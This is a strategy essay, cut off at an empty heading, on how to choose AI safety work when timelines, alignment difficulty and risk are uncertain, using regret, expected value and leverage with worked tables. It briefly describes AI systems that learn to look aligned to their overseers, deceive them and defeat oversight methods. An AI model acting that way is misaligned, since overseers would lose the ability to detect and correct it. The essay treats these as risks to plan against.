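# AI safety work that pays off across timelines, risk levels and degrees of alignment difficulty

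## What does it mean for AI safety work to be robust?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. It covers technical research on the systems, security at the companies that build them, and the laws and institutions that govern them. Much of this work prepares for transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by taking control from humans if misaligned or by doubling the pace of science. Nobody knows when it will arrive or how dangerous it will be, so choosing a project means betting on how the future goes. For example, a researcher who starts a six-year theory project assumes that transformative AI won't arrive before the project is finished.

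Some people in the field think that information security, evaluation capacity, interpretability tools, governance institutions and the training of researchers largely avoid this wager, because they would pay off more or less however things turn out. People usually call such work "robust". Whether the word fits depends on what the work has to withstand and which of several meanings the speaker has in mind.

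### Three things nobody knows

The timeline is the time until transformative AI arrives. Alignment difficulty is how much work it takes to make a powerful AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. The doom level is the probability of an AI catastrophe if nobody does any further safety work.

Timelines, risk levels and alignment difficulty are linked. If alignment is hard, the risk is higher, because developers who make no further safety effort are more likely to end up with a system that works against them. The timeline mainly affects how much of that risk further effort can remove, since there is less room for progress on a hard problem in two years than in twenty.

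Timelines, risk levels and alignment difficulty do not determine one another. People can use a perfectly obedient AI to do terrible things, and Sammy Martin (2023), in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, points out that the misuse risk from aligned transformative AI does not depend on how hard alignment was. Suppose, for illustration, that misuse carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and misalignment adds 5 percentage points if alignment is easy and 50 if it is hard. The total risk is then 15% or 60%. Someone certain that alignment is easy still faces a 15% risk, two thirds of it from misuse, which alignment research does little to reduce.

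People disagree about the danger of AI as much as they do about timelines. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The article calls that timeline an outlier even among people who fear an AI takeover. Some critics it cites take AI's capabilities and risks seriously but expect no runaway acceleration.

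### When transformative AI might arrive

Forecasters predict different milestones. The AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, uses several. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that the company would rather have, working without humans, than the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

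The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier three times in 2026. In April, its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, shifted his median for the Automated Coder (the date by which he thought arrival as likely as not) from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The third revision was much larger. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development, and gave a Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

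The main cause was a report from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Four of its researchers spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic and estimated that the company now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Three months earlier, they had given that less than a 4% chance in even their most aggressive model-based forecast. They extrapolated from there in various ways and got arrival dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028.

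It is unclear how far the METR report should shift anyone's forecast, since Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI published richer data the same month and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar metric. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AIs completing far shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends and forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. Naam's figures concern what AI can finish at work today, while METR's concern how fast one company's models improve, so both could be right. But Naam's figures fit poorly with a forecast in which AIs replace whole research staffs within about a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027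 somewhat below 50%. He also quotes Eli Lifland, whose median was about 2030 before the METR report and is now 2027.

Surveys give timelines at the slow end of the range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted under human direction and review, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. A year earlier, the median had been 2060. The researchers gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, and rewording a question about the same milestone can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. The survey is old by the standards of the field and is probably better evidence of how unsettled expert opinion is than of the right date.

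The philosopher Toby Ord draws a conclusion from this disagreement in *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay that predates the METR report. He gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, which means a 10% chance that it comes before about 2029 and a 10% chance that it comes after about 2126. His threshold is an AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, which differs somewhat from the AI Futures milestones. Even allowing for that difference, his 10% chance before about 2029 is far below a forecast of 35% or more before 2028.

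Ord gives two arguments for a distribution this broad. First, smart and informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow forecast must assume that hardly any of them see the matter more clearly than they do. Second, the forecasters people cite for a single date often hold broad distributions themselves. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo considered 2028 the single most likely year for AI to reach the level of top experts, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arrival by then, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval that extended beyond 2050.

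The second argument is somewhat weaker now that Kokotajlo and his colleagues have moved so much probability into 2027. One objection to the first is that peers deserve equal weight only if they have seen the same evidence, and METR's researchers saw things at Anthropic that outsiders have not. But outsiders cannot check the redacted material, which is a reason to move only part of the way towards METR's view. The evidence at the end of 2026 seems to support a broad distribution with more of its weight in the next two or three years.

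For planning, the breadth of a timeline forecast matters more than its median. Ord splits Kokotajlo's earlier forecast by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. Under this forecast, a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

### How hard alignment might be

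There is no comparable set of forecasts for alignment difficulty, but Martin offers a scale. He defines difficulty as the complexity and effort of guiding an AI system's behaviour, objectives and decisions well enough to mitigate the risks from unaligned AI, and he ranks ten possible worlds by the technique that would suffice in each.

At levels 1 to 3, fairly ordinary training is enough. At level 1, models behave well by default. At level 2, developers need reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. At level 3, developers must also use feedback from AI.

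From level 4 onwards, people can no longer rely on good behaviour as a sign of safety, because a capable system may have learnt to look good to its overseers. At level 4, people need methods for supervising work they could not judge unaided. At level 5 they also need AI assistants that research better supervision, and at level 6 they need interpretability, the study of a model's internal processes, to catch deceptive thinking. At level 7 AI systems defeat all these methods, though researchers can still contain the systems and learn from experiments. At level 8 capabilities jump so suddenly that only theory worked out beforehand helps. Level 9 requires replacing deep learning, the method behind today's systems, and at level 10 alignment is impossible.

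The scale is a ranking, so its steps need not be equal, and Martin suspects that those from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 are big. The order is also open to dispute. In a reply, John Wentworth argued that human feedback directly selects for deceiving the people who give it, so simply instructing a model might remain safe in worlds where training on feedback does not. Another reader, Joseph Bloom, doubted that anyone can usefully rank remedies for systems nobody has yet observed. Martin largely agreed with Bloom but defended the scale as a way to help people orient themselves, mainly those in governance and strategy.

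These objections don't refute one of his observations, which complicates any claim of robustness. A technique that is too weak for the actual difficulty of alignment still makes a system appear aligned, and often makes it more useful and profitable. The same work can therefore solve the problem if alignment is easy but hide it if alignment is hard.

### Four test scenarios

Combining two timelines with two degrees of alignment difficulty gives four scenarios. Transformative AI arrives before 2030 in the short-timeline scenarios and in 2035 or later in the long-timeline ones. Easy alignment means Martin's levels 1 to 3, and hard alignment means level 7 and above. The levels in between also matter, especially for interpretability. The doom level doesn't need a separate axis because it limits how much any safety work can reduce risk. If the doom level is 2%, even perfect work removes only 2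 percentage points of risk.

If timelines are short and alignment is easy, today's leading companies build transformative AI with methods close to today's, and it does what they ask. People who steal the AI, manage it recklessly or use it to seize power are then a greater danger than misaligned AI, and governments have had little time to prepare for any of these threats.

If timelines are short and alignment is hard, the situation resembles the *AI 2027* story, in which a company hands its research to AI systems it has not managed to align, and those systems build their successors. Lifland and colleagues fear roughly this for 2027 and call for a pause in frontier development. In this scenario, only safety work that is finished or nearly finished at the handover can help directly.

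Long timelines would also change the conditions in which safety work is done. Ord, writing for Forethought, imagines a 2035 in which different companies lead, perhaps after a bubble has burst, China may be ahead in chips, and unemployment may be in double digits. People may have stopped listening to those who warned of imminent danger in the 2020s. If alignment is easy in that world, the main remaining problems are misuse, economic upheaval and relations between states, and there is time to build institutions to deal with them.

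If alignment is hard, a long timeline gives new research fields time to mature, including the theoretical work that level 8 requires. But even decades of effort may not be enough. Martin thinks that in the most pessimistic worlds, the best use of testing and interpretability is to prove how bad the situation is, so that people become willing to stop.

### Three meanings of "robust"

People who call a piece of safety work robust may mean that it is useful in many scenarios, that it never does harm, or that it is not far worse than the best available option in any scenario. The standard measure for the third meaning is regret, which is the best available option's payoff in a given scenario minus the payoff of the option chosen.

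An example with invented payoffs shows how the meanings of "robust" differ. A funder can pay for one of three projects: a public archive of AI accidents, better methods for training models on human feedback, or a detailed plan for shutting down a misaligned system in an emergency.

| | Short, easy | Short, hard | Long, easy | Long, hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident archive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
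| Feedback training | 6 | −4 | 5 | 1 | 14 |
| Emergency plan | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The archive does some good in every scenario and no harm in any, so it is robust in the first two senses. It is not robust in the third, because in the short, hard scenario the funder gets 1 when the emergency plan would have brought 10. Feedback training is useful in three of the four scenarios but does damage in the other, where it hides a problem that nobody has time to discover.

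The emergency plan is a bet, meaning work chosen because it would do a great deal of good in one scenario, though little in the others. Yet its largest regret, the furthest it falls short of the best choice in any scenario, is the smallest of the three. One funder could choose the emergency plan and call it robust because it limits that shortfall, while another could choose the archive and call it robust because it is useful in every scenario.

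A project's regret depends on which alternatives are available. Without the emergency plan, the archive's largest regret falls from 9 to 5, though the archive itself is no better. The number of scenarios in which a project helps depends on how one divides up the future, so splitting "short, hard" into five variants would make the emergency plan look much more widely useful. None of the three meanings of robustness uses probabilities. That is attractive under deep uncertainty, when the parties do not know or cannot agree on the odds, but it leaves open how much expected value a robust choice gives up and whether short timelines deserve extra weight.

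For judging actual work, a robust intervention is one that does appreciable good in most plausible scenarios and serious harm in none, which combines the first two meanings. The good must be appreciable because otherwise the archive would qualify just by being harmless.

### From a playbook to investments that suit any timeline

By 2023 some people working on AI risk had begun to speak of a playbook rather than a plan. A plan suits situations where failure is the default and success requires hitting several targets, as in founding a company. Each play in a playbook helps a little even if it only partly succeeds and the other plays fail, and it helps much more if it succeeds fully. For example, a loose, voluntary safety standard that companies could dodge by hiring a lenient auditor would still make careless releases more embarrassing, and a very successful standard could become law if governments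 copied it.

This is robustness against the failure of other people's work, which is not quite the same as robustness against an unknown future. Work that is robust in this sense can also do harm. One of the original plays was to help a careful AI company stay competitive, and its advocates admitted that it had the largest downside on the list. Information security fitted the pattern imperfectly for another reason. A few good specialists could make a powerful system much harder to steal, but even complete success would hardly save a world in which everything else had gone wrong.

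Sarma and colleagues distinguish strategies that make sense only on a particular timeline from investments that are robust whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through an entirely different technology. For governments, the robust investments include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track capability trends and forums for international coordination. Sarma and colleagues argue that these are durable because they build institutional capacity and do not depend on a particular technical design. The timeline-dependent strategies include strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense if the timeline is short, and a wait-and-see approach to workers' jobs, which makes sense if it is long.

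RAND's distinction is useful, but it sorts policies by timeline without considering whether they still work when alignment is hard. It is also less useful for short timelines, because the RAND report acknowledges that many of its recommended preparations may not mature in time under the shortest credible ones. If so, an investment that suits both 2030 and 2050 may do nothing for 2027, the year to which the AI Futures forecasters recently moved much of their probability. Mowshowitz sets a stricter standard. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it fails when 2027 passes uneventfully.

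Five kinds of work could plausibly meet that demand. Information security protects AI systems, especially their model weights, from theft and sabotage. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Evaluation capacity consists of the tests, skilled staff and access to systems needed to find out what an AI can do and how it tends to behave. Interpretability tools let researchers examine what goes on inside a model, so they don't have to rely on its behaviour alone. Governance institutions are the agencies, laws and international arrangements that can set and enforce rules for AI developers. Training new researchers adds people who can do the other four kinds of work, but they take months or years to become useful.

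## How much expected value does a robust choice give up?

These five kinds of work could do some good in almost every scenario and still be the wrong thing to fund if another project would do far more good in one scenario. How much expected value a funder gives up by choosing them depends on how likely that scenario is and how much more good the other project would do there.

The simplest case has one person with one small unit of effort, such as a year's work or a modest grant, and known probabilities for every scenario. The unit has to be small because a large sum can use up the best opportunities, so that later money does less good. The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value:

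expected value = the sum, over all scenarios, of probability × leverage

Leverage is how much good one unit of effort does if a given scenario turns out to be true. A project's expected value is its leverage in each scenario multiplied by that scenario's probability, added up over all the scenarios. For example, a leverage of 10 in a scenario with a 30% chance adds 3 points to the total.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calculates leverage by multiplying the reduction in the risk of an AI takeover by the value of the future if no takeover happens. It puts that value 30 to 50% higher if AI research is fully automated in 2035 than if this happens in 2027. At 50%, a researcher who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to cut it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario for the earlier one to offer more leverage.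 If the 2035 scenario were also twice as likely, the researcher would have to cut risk by more than 3 points in the 2027 scenario for work aimed at that scenario to have the higher expected value.

### A worked example

The payoffs and probabilities below are invented. One point might stand for a one-in-a-million cut in the probability of catastrophe.

| | Short, easy | Short, hard | Long, easy | Long, hard | Expected value |
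|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | |
| Robust option | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Bet | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |

The robust option yields 3 points whatever happens, so its expected value is 3. The bet yields 16 points with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is 3.2. Choosing the robust option therefore gives up 0.2 points of expected value, or 6.25% of what the bet offers.

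The phrase "the price of robustness" comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, where Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim used it as the title of a 2004 article. The idea can be illustrated by a haulier who has to load a lorry without knowing exactly what each crate weighs. If he loads it to the legal weight limit using the expected weights, it will be too heavy whenever the crates weigh more in total than expected. He can leave some room, and the price of robustness is the freight he leaves behind. Bertsimas and Sim's method lets him choose how many heavier-than-expected crates to guard against at once, and so how much freight to give up for safety.

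The haulier accepts a loss to avoid breaking a limit, and he can calculate that loss without assigning probabilities to every possible set of weights. Bertsimas (2011), a survey of the field, contrasts this approach with stochastic optimisation, which starts from a probabilistic description of the uncertainty. The 6.25% figure is a stochastic-optimisation measure, since it is a difference between two expected values. The funder of safety work also has no limit to break. A failed bet does nothing, so the funder gets only a steadier payoff in return for giving up the 6.25%.

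### Why a steady payoff has no value of its own

The bet achieves nothing four times out of five. Many people would choose the robust option for that reason alone, and some would give up much more than 6.25% of the expected value to do so. Expected value doesn't count steadiness as a benefit. If the bet yielded 15 instead of 16 when it succeeded, a one-in-five chance of 15 would rank equal to a certain 3.

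A one-in-a-million cut in the chance of catastrophe is worth the same to the world whether or not the same donor has already achieved several others. Money is different, and it often makes sense to prefer a certain sum to a gamble, because a person's first thousand pounds matter more to them than their tenth thousand.

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) distinguish aversion to risk in how well the world goes from aversion to risk in the difference one makes oneself, which people tend to confuse. They argue that the second conflicts with simply wanting the world to be better.

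One of their examples uses a fair coin. If the agent does nothing, the world will have a value of 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails, say 21, so the world ends up at 10 or 21. B is the better gamble for the world, because both options have a 50% chance of 10, but the other outcome is 21 under B and only 20 under A. B therefore stochastically dominates A, meaning that it is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Yet someone who dislikes variation in their own contribution may well choose A, which guarantees a contribution of 10.

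The coin example resembles the choice between robust work and a bet on the short, hard scenario. Option B, like the bet, helps only in the state that would otherwise go worst. A person who mainly wants to avoid terrible outcomes for the world could have a reason to prefer the bet, although Greaves and colleagues note that aversion to risk in the state of the world can favor either choice.

Individual caution can also make the collective outcome worse. In another of their examples, two donors each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives for certain but does a small amount of harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two donors' risky projects would succeed, so if both take the risk, they are certain to save four lives and do no harm. If both play safe, they also save four lives but do the harm twice.

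Greaves and colleagues stop short of saying that it is wrong to care about making a difference oneself. Someone may knowingly accept a lower expected value to make it more likely that their life's work counts for something. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* treats this aversion to making no difference as one of three kinds of risk aversion, alongside a wish to avoid the worst states of the world and a dislike of ambiguity. Dislike of ambiguity concerns unknown odds, so it doesn't apply when the probabilities are given. A funder who only wants the world to go well gains nothing by giving up the 6.25%.

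### How quickly the answer changes

Small changes in the estimates would erase the bet's lead in the worked example. The two options tie if the probability of the short, hard scenario is 0.1875 instead of 0.2, or if the bet's leverage there is 15 instead of 16. In general, a bet that pays off in only one scenario beats a robust option when its leverage in that scenario is more than 1/p times the robust option's, where p is the scenario's probability. With a probability of 0.2, the bet needs more than 5 times the robust option's leverage, and in the example it has about 5.3 times.

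Larger changes greatly alter how much expected value the robust option gives up. If the leverage is really 10, the bet has an expected value of 2, a third less than the robust option's 3, so the robust option gives up nothing. If the leverage is 40, the bet has an expected value of 8, and the robust option gives up 62.5% of it. The next table also varies the probability and keeps the robust option's payoff at 3.

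| Probability of short, hard | Bet's leverage 10 | Bet's leverage 16 | Bet's leverage 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 6.25% | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 53% | 81% |

When a small update to the forecasts changes which option looks better, the two options must be nearly equal, so picking the wrong one loses little expected value. If the probability of the short, hard scenario falls from 0.2 to 0.18, someone who sticks with the bet gets 2.88 instead of 3, a loss of 4%. Some people still take this kind of sensitivity as a reason to avoid bets altogether. In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development, argues that an intervention is probably too finicky to work on if every small update to the forecasts matters to it. That argument works better as advice against spending weeks on forecasts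 that could only settle a near-tie, or against repeatedly switching projects when each switch takes time. It doesn't help much when the leverage might be 10 or 40.

The expected value that a slow project gives up can vary considerably with the timeline forecast. Ord estimates in *Broad Timelines* that a book takes about five years to have a real impact and that transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving first. The book therefore keeps 80% of its expected value, and it has to be only 1.25 times as good as a project that pays off at once to match it. Lifland and colleagues' forecast from November 2026 gives a 35 to 65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. If the book became useless at that point, it would lose at least 35 to 65% of its expected value and would have to be at least 1.5 to 2.9 times as good as the quick project. Ord thinks that people's best option is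 often several times better than their second best. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering timelines takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains their best about half the time once they take timelines into account.

Leverage is even harder to estimate than probability. Forecasters can compare their predictions of when AI will reach a milestone with what happens, and build up a track record. Nobody can check an estimate of leverage this way, because leverage is the difference between the world with a piece of work and the world without it, and only one of them will exist.

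*Timelines to what*, a post on the grantmaker Coefficient Giving's Substack, shows how much can depend on a single multiplier. In its example, someone could start a policy job in January 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree, which would make them 40% more effective each year from then until the end of 2036. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate, used in the post, is that 15% of the importance of decisions about AI falls before 2029 and 45% between 2029 and 2036. On those figures, the student gives up 15 points and gains 18 (40% of 45), so the degree is worth taking.

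The author then assumes that work before 2029 has three times the leverage of work between 2029 and 2036. The loss rises from 15 points to 45 while the gain stays at 18, so the degree is clearly a mistake. Any multiplier above 1.2 would turn the degree from a net gain into a net loss. The multiplier of three comes from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and the author admits that the leverage figures are "quite possibly" totally wrong.

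A funder who can't say whether a bet's leverage is 10 or 40 doesn't know whether the robust choice gives up none of the expected value or more than half of it. An estimate of that loss therefore means very little without a leverage ratio to support it.

### Work that does harm if the forecast is wrong

Expected value does account for the harm that robust work avoids. Suppose the bet in the worked example is a public campaign warning that transformative AI will arrive before 2030. If it arrives later, the public may stop listening to the campaigners and to others who share their concerns. Ord gives this danger as a reason to be less willing to say things that a long timeline would discredit. If the lost credibility costs 1 point in each of the two long scenarios, the campaign's expected value falls from 3.2 to 2.6, which is lower than the robust option's. A loss of a third of a point in each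 would make the two options equal.

People disagree about how often bets do such damage. One reader who replied to Ord's essay thinks most people should focus on short timelines, and expects such work to do little harm if timelines turn out to be long. That may be right for a technical project that nobody outside the field notices, but it is less convincing for public predictions or for training methods that hide misalignment, where the harm comes from the work achieving its aim.

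### Results that inform later choices

Some work is valuable mainly because it helps people choose better afterwards. Suppose that the chooser in the worked example will have another unit of effort to spend later, and can first find out whether the short, hard scenario is the true one. They would take the bet if it is and the robust option if it isn't:

0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.6

Without the information, the best they could expect was 3.2 points. A study that settled the question would therefore be worth 2.4 points for each later unit of effort it guided. If it guided ten units, it would be worth 24 points, far more than either project achieves directly.

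Real tests make mistakes but can still be useful. Suppose a test detects the short, hard scenario 80% of the time and gives a false alarm in 20% of the other cases. Someone who takes the bet after an alarm, and the robust option otherwise, has an expected value of 4.6. The test is worth 1.4 points per unit, more than half as much as perfect information.

The result has this value only if it arrives in time and could change the choice. If the bet's leverage were only 2, the robust option would be better in every scenario, so knowing the true scenario would not change the choice. Timing is the bigger worry. Ord thinks uncertainty about timelines is very unlikely to go away until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses remain. People may be able to learn more in advance about alignment difficulty by studying existing models. But in the harder worlds on Martin's scale, capable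 systems may have learnt to look good to their overseers, so a test could be least reliable in the scenario where a correct answer matters most.

### Skills and tools that people can redirect

The worked example treats each project as a single payment, as if everyone involved went home afterwards. If 2030 comes without transformative AI, the people who worked on the bet will still have their skills, software and contacts. Suppose that they can then turn to other safety work and do half as much good as if they had chosen the robust option from the start. The bet now pays 1.5 in each long scenario. Since those scenarios have a combined probability of 0.6, this adds 0.9 to its expected value:

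3.2 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 4.1

The share of expected value that the robust choice gives up rises from 6.25% to about 27%. The bet also does some good in three of the four scenarios and no harm in any, so it has become a robust intervention itself if 1.5 points counts as appreciable good.

The robust option might be just as adaptable. If its staff could respond to a warning and raise their payoff in the short, hard scenario from 3 to 6, its expected value would rise to 3.6. That would be higher than the original bet's expected value, but lower than that of the bet whose staff can move on to other work.

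It therefore matters whether people can switch more easily from short-timeline to long-timeline work or the reverse. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, argues that the first switch is easier, because a long timeline leaves people time to change their plans. The reader who replied to Ord also expects short-timeline work to transfer fairly well to long timelines, and long-timeline work to transfer less well to short ones in practice. Forethought gives the example of a research community that forms around short-timeline problems and moves on to others if transformative AI takes longer.

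Delaney points out exceptions such as community building, which takes many years of sequential work that nobody can rush at the end. A team that spends four years on an emergency before starting to build an institution loses four years of building it. Forethought likewise warns that people can't always postpone long-timeline work without losing some of its value. In the worked example, such a loss would reduce the 1.5 points that the redirected team achieves. If those points fell to zero, the bet's expected value would return to 3.2.

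Long-timeline research may also be more useful on a short timeline than it looks. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a very incomplete research agenda could direct future AIs doing research towards a problem that people had no time to solve. Without the agenda, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. This is a reason to give unfinished theory some value in the short-timeline scenarios. But the benefit depends on the AIs doing the research honestly and well, which is more likely if alignment is easy. If timelines are short and alignment is hard, which is the only scenario where the bet has leverage, people would be giving the agenda to AIs they had not managed to align.

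## Which scenarios offer the most leverage?

The bet in the worked example beats the robust option only if it does more than five times as much good in the short, hard scenario. Nobody can measure that ratio directly, so people have argued about where their work would matter most from indirect signs, such as how many others would be working on the problem and how close the outcome would be.

### The case for acting as if time is short

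If AI systems take over AI research by the end of 2027, the people working on safety today will have done most of the safety work before that point. A longer timeline gives governments and universities time to take an interest, and each newcomer adds less as the field grows. Short timelines also look more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce.

People already in the field may have more influence over what happens soon than over what happens later. Daniel Kokotajlo leaned towards this view in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* (2020). He thought that if transformative AI came within seven years, OpenAI had a 40% chance of building it, DeepMind 20% and everyone else 40%. People who shared his concerns already worked at the leading companies, whereas on a longer timeline a less sympathetic company or a national government might build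 it. He also expected his ideas to reach someone who mattered through a chain of acquaintances, and that chain was much shorter in the United States, where his former boss lived in the same house as a top OpenAI researcher, than in China.

Kokotajlo's forecast has only partly held up. Anthropic did not exist when he wrote, so one of today's leading companies falls under "everyone else". But its founders were former OpenAI staff from the circles in which he expected to have influence.

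Readers of the post raised other objections. One argued that a person's influence need not rise or fall with their country's, just as most people's incomes hardly follow GDP. The same reader doubted that anyone could do much on a short timeline if the technical pieces were public and assembling them was profitable. Another expected to have little influence if AI arrived within four years, and planned for timelines of 4 to 25 years. But if AI arrives late, a war or a breakdown in public reasoning could leave everyone unable to steer it by then, which is a reason to give long timelines less weight.

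The neglectedness argument can be roughly quantified. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the field's money and staff, at 10 to 25% a year. At those rates the community would be 2.1 to 6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027. If doubling the field halves what one more person adds, a unit of effort would do 2.1 to 6 times as much good on a 2027 timeline as on a 2035 one. This assumes that the unit stays the same size, but a donor who invests the money, or a researcher who trains others, may increase their contribution as fast as the field grows and lose nothing by waiting.

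A scenario's leverage depends on how much of its risk one more unit of effort can remove, not just on how dangerous it is. Delaney points out that for someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely overall, much of the remaining risk probably lies on unusually short timelines. For example, if short timelines have a 25% chance and a 40% risk of catastrophe, while long ones have a 75% chance and a 10% risk, the short timelines contribute 10 percentage points of risk and the long ones 7.5. But extra effort offers no leverage in a scenario where catastrophe would arrive before that effort could help. After weighing considerations on both sides, Delaney suggests focusing on the 30th percentile of one's timeline forecast, which is somewhat earlier than the median.

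### What a future without AI takeover is worth

In Forethought's note, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill argue that this debate overlooks how the value of a future without an AI takeover varies with the timeline. They compare three scenarios, in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI. Better software drives a rapid increase in capabilities, and no binding international agreement is in place. The safety field has plenty of money but can't spend most of it in time. In the 2035 scenario, other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders, and China may be ahead. People have had a decade to get used to AI at its present level or above. In the 2045 scenario, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and capabilities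 probably rise more slowly once AI research is automated.

Taylor and MacAskill then separate two ways of improving the long-term future:

takeover impact = reduction in the probability of takeover × value of a future without takeover

trajectory impact = increase in the value of a future without takeover × probability of avoiding takeover

Research on keeping AI systems under control has takeover impact. Preventing a small group from using obedient AI to seize power has trajectory impact, because it improves a future in which humans remain in charge.

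To estimate the value of a future without takeover, they assume that nearly all of that value comes from the chance of a near-best future. A near-best future requires four things. Control of almost all resources must not fall to fewer than 20 people, and no other catastrophe must wreck civilisation. Enough people with good starting values must hold power. Those people must also not fix their values too early, and they must manage to bargain with people whose values differ. Each probability in the table assumes that the conditions above it hold, so the bottom row is the product of all four.

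| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
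| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both authors think the future would be best if automation came in 2035. Taylor estimates that if the United States dominates, the risk of a coup is about 22% on the shortest timeline and 10% on the middle one. The estimate is lower for the middle timeline because a slower rise in capabilities gives people more time to prepare. By 2045 China is more likely to lead, and both authors think extreme concentration of power is considerably more likely if China leads.

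The thresholds follow from the bottom row. Call the reduction in takeover risk that someone could achieve in the two scenarios r₂₀₂₇ and r₂₀₃₅. On Taylor's figures, the earlier scenario offers more leverage if

0.21 × r₂₀₂₇ > 0.27 × r₂₀₃₅

Effort aimed at 2027 must therefore cut risk by at least 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 times as much, or 29% more. MacAskill's figures give 0.068/0.044, or 54% more. To justify aiming at 2045 instead of 2035, effort would have to cut risk by 93% more on Taylor's figures and 58% more on MacAskill's. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which would bring her 93% down to about 75%.)

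Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the two rows about values and reflection. Using only the first two rows would lower the thresholds to about 4% and 6%. Taylor calls her numbers for values and reflection illegible guesses, and MacAskill has particularly little confidence in the last row. They also warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the 2027 future the most valuable. Effort aimed at 2027 would then be worth more even if it reduced risk by slightly less.

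Whether someone clears the threshold depends on what they can offer. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who are ready to start now would clear it and should focus on shorter timelines. They think funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035. If automation came in 2027, the field would be short of people more than money, and funders would struggle to find projects that could use tens of billions of dollars well. A later, slower transition might also let funders pay for large numbers of human-level AI systems to do research while humans still controlled them.

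For trajectory work, they tentatively favour longer timelines, such as 2045, because they expect the probability of avoiding takeover to rise as timelines lengthen. If that probability were 60% in the 2027 scenario and 80% in the 2045 scenario, the same improvement to the future would be worth a third more in the latter. They don't know whether such improvements would also be easier to make in 2045. People would understand the problems better, but those who care about them would probably have less influence, especially over a Chinese or government-run project.

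Forethought's thresholds correct the argument for short timelines but don't settle it. They show how much more risk reduction the 2027 scenario must offer, but the note gives no numerical estimate of how much it does offer. The factor of 1.3 to 1.5 is also small compared with the gap between Ord's timeline forecast and that of Lifland and colleagues.

### How close the outcome is

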